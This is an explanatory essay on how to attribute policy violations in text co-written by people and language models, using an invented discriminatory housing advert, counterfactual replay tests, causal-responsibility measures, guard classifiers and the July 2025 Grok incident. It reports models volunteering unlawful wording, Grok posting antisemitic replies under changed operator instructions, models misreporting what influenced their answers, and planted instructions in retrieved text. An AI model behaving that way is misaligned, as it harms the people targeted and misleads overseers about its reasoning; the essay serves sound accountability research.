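# Attributing blame for policy violations in text co-written by a person and an AI

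## How a person and an AI write a text together, and how it can break a rule

Many people now write with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write in reply to instructions. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) cites an OpenAI study in which writing was the most common work task on ChatGPT, at about 40% of work messages. Some of the resulting emails, essays and adverts break a law, a university rule or a platform policy. A monitor, such as a court, a disciplinary panel or an automated filter, then has to work out where the offending words came from. Here, "monitor" means any person or system that checks a text against a rule and assigns the violation to someone.

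The monitor can explain a violation in three main ways. The user may have steered the model to it, the model may have introduced it without being asked, or both may have contributed to a violation that neither would probably have produced alone. If the monitor chooses the wrong explanation, it either punishes a person for words the model introduced or excuses a person who asked for them. The right explanation depends on what happened during drafting, which usually involves more steps and more people than one writer using one chat box.

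### From system prompt to publication

Suppose a landlord opens the writing assistant on a property-listing site to advertise a two-bedroom flat. The company that runs the site has already written a system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that the user usually never sees. In it, the company might ask for warm descriptions of under 120 words, or for adverts that "speak to the ideal tenant". The second instruction could matter a good deal if the advert later breaks a rule.

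The landlord's request comes next, often with pasted material such as last year's advert, some notes or an email from a managing agent. The system may also retrieve text itself, such as a page about the neighbourhood or a few similar listings. The model takes all of this as input and generates a draft from it.

The AI's text can get into the document in several ways. A chat assistant returns a block of text for the writer to copy. An inline assistant suggests the next phrase or a replacement sentence, which the writer accepts or ignores. Newer tools edit the document directly. Xiao lists agents in Grammarly and Microsoft Word, as well as general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which read and change files on the writer's machine.

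The landlord then accepts the draft, edits it or asks for another, and may repeat this many times before posting. In Xiao's description of a typical paragraph, the author drafts it, has the AI proofread it, rewords a sentence, asks for a citation, and finally has the AI shorten the result, which is the only version readers see.

An older theory of composition divides writing into planning, writing and reviewing. In *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) argue that with a language model this becomes planning, delegating and reviewing, and the human becomes an editorial decision maker. The person has the final say over the text but may barely have read it. Yukita and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who wrote essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them, and many could not recall their topic a few weeks later.

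### Who controls what

The developer trains the model, which shapes what the model tends to write without specific instructions. The developer also sets the terms on which others may use it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to weigh the parties to a conversation. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then "operators" (the companies that build products on the model), then users, though the ordering is not strict. Operators can change or restrict the model's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the operator's limits.

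In the landlord's case the operator is the listing site. It controls the system prompt, the retrieval and the form in which suggestions appear, and by accepting Anthropic's usage policies such a company takes on responsibility for appropriate use on its platform. It is often not watching the conversation in real time, however. Askell and colleagues tell the model to assume by default that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions. A landlord can therefore receive wording that the listing site asked for and sincerely believe that the model came up with it. (A developer testing their own app is operator and user at once, and then this problem disappears.)

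The user controls the request, the pasted material, the edits and the decision to publish.

Third parties control only the text that the model reads. Whoever wrote the agent's email or a neighbouring listing may not know that a model will process it. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should treat instructions inside such material as information and not simply obey them. If the email includes the line "tell them adults only", a model behaving as intended would note the line but decide what to do from the landlord's own request. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match this intent.

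The model is involved only as a cause. Its training and some randomness in generation determine the wording of a draft, so the draft can contain words that no person chose. The model does not decide whether the advert goes live.

### The housing advert and the law behind it

The landlord is invented, but the rule comes from the Fair Housing Act. Section 3604(c) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to "make, print, or publish" a housing advertisement that indicates a preference or limitation based on race, religion, familial status or several other characteristics. Causing someone else to do so is also unlawful. Familial status means, roughly, that a child under 18 lives with a parent, a legal custodian or someone the parent has authorised in writing. The protection also covers anyone who is pregnant or in the process of securing custody of a child.

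The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Act, and its *Advertising and Marketing* page gives "no children" as an example of wording that may violate it. An owner who lives in a building of up to four units is exempt from most of the Act's ban on discrimination but not from the part on advertising. HUD charged a Chicago landlord over a 2006 online advert for a "Great apartment for a single person" in an owner-occupied three-storey building.

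The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* exempt qualifying housing for older persons from the familial-status rules, so the two words in the example can be lawful for a retirement complex but unlawful for the flat next door.

For ordinary housing, courts judge an advert by how an ordinary reader would understand it. In *Stanley Jancik, Petitioner, v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a newspaper advert for a one-bedroom flat that included the words "mature person preferred" and upheld HUD's finding of a violation. The finding did not require proof that Jancik intended to discriminate, but the court treated evidence of intent as relevant. There was plenty of it, including his telling one caller that he did not want teenagers in the building. The penalty, which also covered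 his questions to callers about race, was $10,000 plus damages.

An advert can break the Act even if the landlord didn't mean it to and the software wrote the words, though the drafting record might still matter as evidence of what the words meant. The landlord also can't name the software as the offender, because the Act's definition of a "person" lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, trustees and others, but not programs.

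Now suppose that the published advert ends with the words "No children", and that there are three versions of how they got there.

- **Version A.** The landlord typed "no kids" in the request, and the model tidied it up.
- **Version B.** The landlord asked only for a lively advert. The model added the exclusion, and the landlord posted the draft as it stood.
- **Version C.** The landlord asked for an advert aimed at "quiet professionals". The model wrote "not suitable for children", and the landlord shortened this to "no children".

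On a first reading, A is steered, B is volunteered and C is compounded. These labels are provisional because each depends on what the model would have written if the landlord had asked differently, which isn't in the stories.

Blame is harder to assign in version C than it looks, because the request may have been a problem before the model wrote anything. Achtenberg (1995), in *Guidance Regarding Advertisements Under §804(c) of the Fair Housing Act*, told HUD staff that adverts may not state a preference for adults, couples or singles, but that "quiet streets" is fine because it describes the neighbourhood. "Quiet professionals" describes people, and the Iowa Civil Rights Commission's *Summary of Advertisement Analyses* warns that adverts aimed at "professionals" may indicate to an ordinary reader that families are unwelcome. The Commission judged one advert discriminatory for saying that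 "professional working people and retirees" occupied the units. A court might be more lenient than this one state agency, but the landlord could have asked for an unlawful advert without knowing it.

HUD has withdrawn some of its guidance on the Act. Its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) withdrew eight documents with effect from September 2025, including 2024 guidance on digital housing adverts. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists 13 more. Achtenberg's memo is on neither list. According to HUD's notice, the text of the Act remains enforceable and people can still bring their own lawsuits within two years.

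*A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (2024) gives an example of GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of the time, breaking fair housing rules in a property chat, which shows that version B can happen but little more. In *Assessing Sources of Bias*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2025) try to separate the sources of bias. They took 800 property listings from four US cities and planned tests on seven models, starting with a neutral prompt and then adding the zip code, a cue about the surroundings and an explicit racial identity. Subtracting each prompt's results from those of the next isolates the effect of each addition. They attribute the effect of the surroundings cue to the model's training and the effect of naming a race to the user.

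In their early results, the tone of the descriptions stayed highly positive and barely changed between prompts, although mentioning race led to more language-related hallucinations. The study's design suits the question better than its measure of tone does, because an advert can be cheerful throughout and still include the line "No children".

"Steering" has a separate meaning in fair housing law, where it refers to guiding home seekers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race or another protected characteristic. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) examines whether language models do this, and notes that the Fair Housing Act covers even implicit, unsolicited recommendations. A model could steer a buyer in this sense without any user having steered the model.

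### Three kinds of rule

The Fair Housing Act is a rule about what the final text says. Versions A, B and C break it equally, because the reader sees the same words.

Other rules concern how someone made the text, so a text can be accurate, lawful and harmless and still break them. Some forbid AI help, and others allow it only if the writer discloses it. Xiao notes that some journals and conferences require authors to disclose substantive uses of generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a similar New York City proposal, which would require disclosure when rental listings use AI-altered images.

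Other rules govern what the model itself may output. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and distinguishes it from the usage policies, which tell people how they may use the product. Users and operators can change the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules, which include rules against behaviour that violates laws. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) states that the model should obey user and developer instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When a model departs from it, the developer has a defect to fix, and the user may have done nothing wrong.

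Suppose that the listing site requires a label on every AI-written advert, and that the model's developer forbids it to write discriminatory ones. The three rules then come apart:

| What happened | Rule on what the text says | Rule on how it was made | Rule on model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord writes "No children" by hand | Broken | Kept | Does not apply |
| Model drafts a lawful advert; landlord leaves off the label | Kept | Broken | Kept |
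| Model adds "No children"; landlord deletes it, then posts with the label | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Version B, posted without the label | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Model writes "No children" for a qualifying retirement complex; landlord posts with the label | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A monitor who establishes one violation has therefore not established the other, since proof that a model wrote the advert is not evidence about whether it is lawful, or vice versa. Who caused the violation also depends on the rule. When the rule requires a label, the landlord is the obvious person to hold responsible if it is missing, whatever the model wrote. When the rule governs model output, the developer owes an explanation even in version A, since the model should arguably have declined to include the exclusion.

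### What evidence survives, and who has it

The transcript, which records the user's messages and the model's replies, is one of three kinds of evidence that can help reconstruct how a text was drafted. The deploying company usually holds it, and sometimes the developer does too. The user can often open a copy in the app, but that copy is likely to lack the system prompt and may lack whatever the system retrieved.

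The edit trace is the sequence of drafts, insertions, deletions, pastes and accepted suggestions that led to the final text. If anyone kept it, it is stored with the maker of the writing software or on the writer's own device. Some tools, such as Grammarly Authorship, are made to record parts of it. Only the finished text is available to everyone, including the publisher and the would-be tenant who complains.

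In the housing example, the finished text is identical in all three versions, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The transcript distinguishes A from B because it shows whether the landlord's message included "no kids". For version C, the transcript ends at "not suitable for children", and only the edit trace shows that the landlord cut this down to "no children". But the edit trace can't distinguish A from B if the landlord copied the draft out of a chat window, because both then appear as a single paste ending in "no children".

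The person with the most reason to complain therefore tends to have the least informative evidence, while the landlord can choose which parts of a transcript to show. Even an honest landlord's account is a poor substitute for the transcript. Xiao cites a study by Zindulka and colleagues in which people misremembered, after one week, whether ideas and text had come from them or from an AI. Correct attribution fell most when the person and the AI had worked on the text together.

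## Steered, volunteered or compounded: definitions and tests

The labels on versions A, B and C are provisional even with a complete transcript, because a transcript can't show what the model would have written for a different request.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make a similar complaint about research on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers commonly explain a failed run by having a person or a model read the log and name the mistake, but this can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's history to change the history and run the agent again. Models are also poor at identifying the responsible step from a log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that their best accuracy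 on one benchmark was about 14%.

### Two changes that separate the findings

The findings rest on two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. One changes the user's input and keeps the model, and the other changes the model and keeps the input.

| Finding | Meaning | Neutral input, same model | Same input, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
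| Steered | The violation appears because of what the user asked for or supplied, and the model would not otherwise have produced it | Violation goes | Violation usually stays |
| Volunteered | The model produces the violation although nothing in the user's input called for it | Violation stays | Violation usually goes |
| Compounded | The violation needs both parties: neither the user's input nor the model's tendencies would probably have produced it alone | Violation goes | Violation goes |

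A model's wording varies from run to run, so "goes" means that the violation becomes rare. The volunteered row includes "usually" because models share habits. If most models add exclusions to property adverts unasked, swapping one for another doesn't remove the exclusion, even though the landlord didn't ask for it.

Changing only the input can't separate steered from compounded, since the violation disappears in both cases. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, use an input-only method to identify which of a user's messages led a model to an unsafe reply. They replace a passage with neutral text, replay the conversation and measure how far the unsafe score falls. A drop of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence that the passage led to the reply, and a drop between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. The method can blame only the user's words. This suits a study of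 how people get round safeguards, but it means the method can never classify a violation as volunteered.

### Running a replay test

In a replay test, the monitor runs the model again many times with one part of the input changed, to see how often the violation recurs. For the advert, the steps could be:

1. Decide what counts as the violation before running anything. Here it might be any wording that excludes or discourages children. A fixed rule is a better checker than another model, because a model's judgements, as Shah notes, add noise of their own.
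2. Rebuild everything the model received: the system prompt, earlier messages, pasted and retrieved text, plus the model version and its settings.
3. Run the original input again, unchanged, perhaps a hundred times.
4. Replace the user's input with a neutral one and run that a hundred times.
5. Switch to a reference model, meaning a second model that serves as the yardstick, and run both inputs on it.
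6. Compare the four rates, with a margin of error for each.

Canale and Soulis (2026) show why step 3 matters in *ReplayRCA*. They test whether replacing a single action can make an agent's failed run succeed. They also replay the original action five times from the same point and subtract its success rate from the repair's, so that the repair gets no credit for a run that would have recovered anyway. A monitor who compares one offending draft with one clean rerun has no such control, and the difference may be due to chance.

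The neutral input should keep the task and drop only the part under suspicion, as in "Write an advert for my two-bedroom flat". "Write an advert that complies with fair housing law" would be unsuitable because it might suppress the exclusion even in version B, where the landlord contributed nothing to it. Canale and Soulis similarly warn that the step at which a correction rescues a run may not be the step where the run first went wrong.

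The choice of reference model depends on what the monitor wants to know. The previous version of the same model would show what an update changed, while a competitor's model would show whether this one is unusually prone to the violation. If the reference model is equally prone, the measured contribution of the landlord's model is zero, even if both violate the policy often. The system prompt has to stay the same when the models are swapped, or the test can't separate the operator's influence from the developer's.

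*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) is a precedent for varying both the person's side and the assistant's. The researchers changed one message from a participant while keeping the conversation history and the assistant fixed. They then repeated the experiment on four assistant models from three providers, and the causal relationships held. If the relationships had appeared with only one model, that model's quirks would have been part of the explanation.

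### Version C in numbers

Suppose a monitor runs the test on version C and gets the following **invented** rates. Each is the share of drafts that exclude children.

| | Reference model | This model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral input | 0% | 2% |
| Landlord's input ("quiet professionals") | 5% | 40% |

On its own, the landlord's phrase raises the rate by 5 points, and this model raises it by 2. If the effects simply added up, the two together would give 7%. The rest is the interaction:

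40 − 5 − 2 + 0 = 33 points

Out of every 100 drafts, 40 exclude children. At most 2 of those 40 would have done so with the neutral input, and at most 5 with the reference model. The remaining 33 or more needed both the landlord's phrase and this model, so the finding is compounded.

Some monitors will want to divide the 40 points between the parties. The usual tool is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing out what a group produces together. Each party's share is the amount the rate rises when that party joins, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

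- If the landlord's input joins first, it adds 5 points (0 to 5) and the model then adds 35 (5 to 40).
- If the model joins first, it adds 2 points (0 to 2) and the landlord's input then adds 38 (2 to 40).

The user's share is (5 + 38) / 2 = 21.5 points, the model's is (2 + 35) / 2 = 18.5, and together they make 40.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and state that it is the only method that satisfies a certain set of desirable properties. Shah's reason for using it is more practical. If a failure needs two bad steps and we test each one while the other stays bad, both look fully responsible and the failure is counted twice. In an artificial example with two such steps, Shah estimated their Shapley values at 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was 0.909 against a true value of 0.91.

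I'd be wary of what a disciplinary panel might do with 21.5 and 18.5, though.

The four rates are more informative for a panel than the shares, which don't establish that the landlord is slightly more to blame. The Shapley value gives each side half of the interaction by rule, whatever happened in the drafting, so the 3-point gap comes entirely from the two small rates, 5% and 2%. With a hundred drafts in each cell, the 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 11% for the 5% rate and 1% to 7% for the 2% rate, so a second batch could easily reverse the order.

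### When either cause would have been enough

The replay test is a repeated version of an old legal test, the "but for" test, which is the main test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Under this test, a defendant's action is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In version C, the harm probably would not have happened without the landlord's phrase, and probably not without the choice of model either, so both are causes.

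The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire as the example. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Take away the match and the forest still burns; the same goes for the lightning. By the but-for test, nothing caused the fire. (If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each passes the test, and the case resembles a compounded violation.)

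An advert can have the same structure. If the landlord typed "no kids" and the model kept it and added "adults only" further down, removing either line alone would still leave the advert unlawful. None of the three findings fits the advert as a whole, so the monitor should record two violations, one steered and one volunteered. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts hold both defendants liable when each of two culpable acts would have been enough to cause the harm.

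Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle the problem by letting other facts change first. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome hinges on the cause in question. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1. For the advert with two offending lines, one change (deleting the other line) makes each line decisive, so each has degree 1/2.

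These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares. If version C is simplified so that the violation needs both the phrase and the model, k is 0 and each has degree 1, for a total of 2. The measure seems to track how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which the measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did.

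A harder problem is pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock smashes it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suppose the landlord typed "no kids" and the model tidied up the wording, but the model would have added an exclusion anyway. The violation persists when the landlord's input is replaced with a neutral one, so a replay test would classify it as volunteered, even though the words in the advert came from the landlord.

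Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Chockler and Halpern's model handles this case correctly only when it includes variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Suzy's degree of responsibility is then 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Replay rates lack that detail because they measure how often a violation would occur under different conditions. The transcript is needed to determine which route produced the violation in a particular case.

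### A formula for people working with AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the same ideas to joint decisions. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the others and on chance. For the advert, one equation would give the draft as a function of the request, the model and some randomness, and another would give the published text as a function of the draft and the landlord's edits. An action changes one of the equations. The blameworthiness of action a, compared with a reference action a′, is

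δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(outcome given a) − P(outcome given a′)}

With the invented rates, the landlord's choice of "quiet professionals" over a neutral request scores 40 − 2 = 38 points, and the listing site's choice of this model over the reference model scores 40 − 5 = 35. The scores total 73, well over the 40 points to be explained, because both include the interaction. They can be used to work out how much each party could have reduced the risk, but not to divide a penalty. Qi and colleagues also allow a discount when the action saves money or time, and they object to the Shapley value because they think using it may put blame on whoever contributes more to a task.

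Qi and colleagues classify each error by whether a person working alone would also have made it. If so, the error is "inevitable", and the human is responsible only if the AI had flagged the case for review. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the flagging. They are also responsible for "avoidable" errors, which a person alone would not have made. In a test on chest X-rays, with a stronger image classifier standing in for the doctor, the researchers counted 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, of which the weaker AI had flagged two.

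This part of the framework fits co-writing badly. The landlord sees every draft whether or not the model flags anything, and drafting is a sequence of decisions, which Qi and colleagues leave to future work. Their essay-grading example also departs from the formula, which requires a comparison with a real alternative such as human-only grading. They instead subtract the system's agreement score, 0.478, from a perfect 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522.

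### Three hard examples

**A leading question.** The landlord asks, "It's not really a place for kids, is it?", and the draft warns families off. The landlord seems to have steered the model, but it might have written the warning anyway. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answer depends on a user's suggestion or merely agrees with it. They ask a question with the suggestion included, then sample four answers without it. When the model adopts the suggested answer, they count the suggestion as influential if that answer appears at most once in the four reruns, and as making no difference if it appears three or four times. They don't score cases where it appears twice.

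If the exclusion appears just as often without the landlord's question, the finding is "volunteered". If it disappears, the monitor still needs the reference model to choose between "steered" and "compounded". A question that would lead most models to write the exclusion suggests "steered", and one that would do so only with an unusually agreeable model suggests "compounded".

Asking the chatbot whether the question influenced it would be easier, but its answer is weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models what they had relied on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine models acknowledged it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71%, but also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Training one small open model on the results of removal tests improved its reports, raising its score from 0.49 to 0.86 on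 a scale where guessing scores 0.50.

A tenant pastes in a neighbour's abusive message and asks for an English version, and a filter flags the output. Removing the message would remove the abuse, while switching models probably wouldn't. Under the definitions, the output is therefore steered, even if the tenant wants the translation for a police report. This classification is about where the abuse came from. The tenant's purpose matters only later, when someone decides on blame.

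The result also depends on how the monitor defines the violation. If only abuse absent from the source counts, a faithful translation contains no violation. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a collection of over a million posts from conversations involving the chatbot Grok, includes a translation that did add profanity. A user asked Grok to translate a sympathetic post about floods in Nepal, "but add curse words", in the style of Snoop Dogg. The profanity in the reply came from the user's request. If the user had asked only for a translation and Grok had added the profanity anyway, the finding would have been classed as volunteered.

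Pasted text raises another difficulty because a model may react to the apparent speaker as well as to the words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a control that keeps the text identical but attributes it to a different source. They cite an experiment in which models openly corrected the same wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared under a user, tool or memory label than when they appeared as the model's own reasoning. A monitor could therefore replay the neighbour's message once as a quoted document and once as the tenant's own words.

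**An accepted suggestion.** The landlord is typing in an editor that suggests the next phrase. It offers "ideal for a couple without children", and the landlord presses Tab to accept the suggestion. The landlord made no request, so the input is the text before the cursor. If the model keeps suggesting the phrase after neutral openings, it volunteered the phrase.

The landlord's acceptance is a but-for cause of the published violation, because the advert would not contain the phrase if the landlord had ignored it. So is pressing "post" in versions A, B and C. But if accepting a suggestion counted as user input to that suggestion, no published phrase could ever be classed as volunteered. The monitor should therefore test the suggestion and the publication as separate outcomes, and use "steered", "volunteered" and "compounded" only for how the wording arose. The accepted phrase also becomes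 part of the input for the next suggestion, so influence can build up over many turns.

### Grok in July 2025

So far we have considered two parties who might be to blame, the user and the model. On 8 July 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes one exchange in which a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", meaning that users had steered it (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*).

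xAI gave a different account at the end of the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement at length and notes that some of the Nazi references had come without any prompting. According to xAI, an update to upstream code on the night of 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. They included lines telling Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". The effect, xAI said, was that Grok followed earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones. The company found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. That is a replay test on the operator's input.

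A simpler replay test could have supported Musk's first account. If a monitor had counted the whole thread as user input and replaced it with neutral posts, the hateful replies would probably have become rare, and the monitor would have concluded that the user steered Grok. But a user who asked an ordinary question beneath an extremist's post supplied none of the extremism. It came from a third party, and xAI's instructions made Grok echo it. To detect this, the monitor has to vary the question, the rest of the thread and the operator's instructions separately. Together with the choice of model, that makes sixteen combinations instead of four.

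The users may share some of the blame. xAI said in its statement that certain prompts could draw out unethical or controversial opinions, and the question about "this problem" looks like bait, so some of the replies may well have been compounded. A change to the system prompt is a competing explanation. Czopek reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's published system prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. One critic quoted by Axios blamed Musk's recent prompts for the outburst, but also noted that Grok had used one of the antisemitic phrases hundreds of times and that this was nothing new. xAI was investigating itself, and its statement doesn't give the rate of such replies before and after the change.

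In Migliarini and colleagues' study of Grok's replies between March and early October 2025, an automated classifier flagged 366 replies as toxic, or 0.09%. The researchers read these and found that the toxicity was rarely unprompted and mostly followed a request to play a character or a user's own hostile tone. This fits Musk's account better than xAI's, but it can't establish what happened in July, because X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers collected their data.

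An earlier incident was less ambiguous. In May 2025 Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Nothing in those questions called for the remarks, so from the user's side they were volunteered. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. A finding that text was volunteered can therefore clear the user without showing whether the developer's training or someone's instructions were at fault.

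### Where replay breaks down

xAI could run its experiments because it had the model, the code and the old instructions. An outsider usually has none of these. Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after the posts, so anyone who tried the same questions on the public chatbot a week later would have been testing a different model. A landlord who faces a complaint months after posting an advert may have the same problem.

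The context can also be lost. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that hidden state and changing external services limit what anyone can reconstruct from a text log. If the listing site fed similar adverts to the model, those adverts may have changed or been removed by the time of the test.

Even a careful reconstruction can be wrong, and a monitor can't rule out an error by checking that reruns agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when failures were uncommon and in 20 when failures were more frequent. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence, and restoring it fixed every mismatch. The experiment involved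 no language model, and the final task results never changed, so it is unclear how much this matters for drafts.

Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and so reports how often a replay matches instead of assuming that it does. Subramanian and colleagues discard any trial whose baseline fails to reproduce the original exactly. Researchers with thousands of conversations can discard some of them, but a panel with one accused student has to work with rates. A rate of 40% shows what this input and model tend to produce but leaves some doubt about the draft in question.

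The result also depends on the choice of neutral input, and more computing power won't help with that. "Write an advert for my flat" removes the landlord's whole phrase, while "Write an advert for my quiet flat" removes only "professionals". If the exclusion appeared in 2% of drafts with the first and 15% with the second (again, invented numbers), the landlord's measured effect would fall from 38 points to 25. Halpern accepts that there is no single right choice of variables and that disputes about causes are often disputes about how to model the situation. A monitor can at least try several reasonable neutral inputs and report them all. If the finding changes between them, the replay test hasn't established who caused the violation.

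## Finding where in a conversation the violation first appeared

A panel that can't rerun the model can still search the transcript, if it has one, for the earliest message that contains the violation. In version A of the advert, that message is the landlord's request, which includes "no kids", and in version B it is the model's draft. This takes much less work than a replay test, and software can do it for millions of conversations. But it shows only where the violation first appears, and the cause may be elsewhere.

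### Labelling the message and the reply separately

Companies that run chatbots often check conversations with a guard, a second model that classifies text as acceptable or not. Many guards judge the user's message and the model's reply separately. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each as safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard should flag a user's message if it raises a harmful topic or is meant to elicit an unsafe reply, but flag a reply only if it gives harmful information or advice.

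With two labels there are four combinations:

| User's message | Model's reply | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Landlord asks for a lively advert and gets one | No violation so far; any exclusion in the published advert came later |
| Violating | Clean | Landlord asks for "no kids"; the draft leaves it out | The user tried to steer, and the model didn't follow |
| Violating | Violating | Version A | Steered, or possibly compounded |
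| Clean | Violating | Version B | Volunteered, unless something else explains it |

Two violating labels don't establish that the user steered the model, because a different model might have refused. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven models. The label on the prompt matched the label on the reply in only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. (Some of this is a mismatch of definitions, since many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions and didn't ask for anything harmful.)

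The differences between the models are more informative. At least one of the seven models replied harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, and only one did so for 159. If six models handle a request safely, the seventh model's harmful reply looks compounded. Each model answered each prompt only once, though, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

A violating reply to a clean message is evidence that the model volunteered the violation, because that message didn't ask for it. It isn't proof, because the violation may have originated earlier in the conversation. For example, a landlord may have asked three messages earlier for a rental advert that excludes children, or pasted in last year's advert with "adults only" at the bottom. The model also receives text that the user didn't write. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out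 that this can include web pages and documents with planted instructions.

A harmless message can also be part of the cause. A guard would probably label "quiet professionals" as harmless, so the labels would suggest that the model added the exclusion in version C unprompted, but the replay test classified that version as compounded.

Whether a message counts as harmless also depends on who labels it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, labels in public test sets differ more for users' messages than for replies. The Qwen Team attributes this to some policies letting a borderline message through and checking how the model responds, while others block the message. The same request could therefore fall in the "clean" row under one policy and the "violating" row under another, which would change who appears to be at fault in the same conversation.

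### How accurate the labels are

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations) with recall (the share of real violations that the guard flags). A perfect guard scores 100. The table gives average scores on English tests. The *GLiGuard* (2026) figures come from its own developers, and the rest come from the Qwen Team.

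| Guard | F1 on users' messages | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| GLiGuard | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |

Qwen3Guard's averages are slightly inflated because the Qwen Team used the better score from a strict and a loose setting on each test. Among newer guards, HaloGuard 2.0 averages 83.6 on replies and the 4B version of *SingGuard* (2026) averages 88.0, again on somewhat different tests.

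All four guards in the table do worse on replies than on messages. Part of the gap may come from the tests, which differ for the two. But *SingGuard* offers a plausible reason why replies would be harder to judge, which is that a guard has to work out whether the reply gives harmful help, and spotting harmful intent isn't enough. This is a problem for attribution, because a finding that the model volunteered something depends on judging the reply.

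A guard can also get a good average score without assessing the reply. Lenin and colleagues built pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply, so a guard could tell them apart only by the reply. A guard they had trained on ordinary data got 13.9% of the pairs right. About 98% of the unsafe replies in that data were harmful from the first word, and the guard had learned to classify replies from the prompt. Lenin and colleagues then trained it further on 106,043 examples designed to correct this, and averaged the old and new versions. This raised the F1 from 72.8 to 83.6.

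If a guard bases its label for the reply on the request, that label adds no information to the request's own label. The guard will flag a refusal of a bad request as a violation and miss a bad reply to an innocent request.

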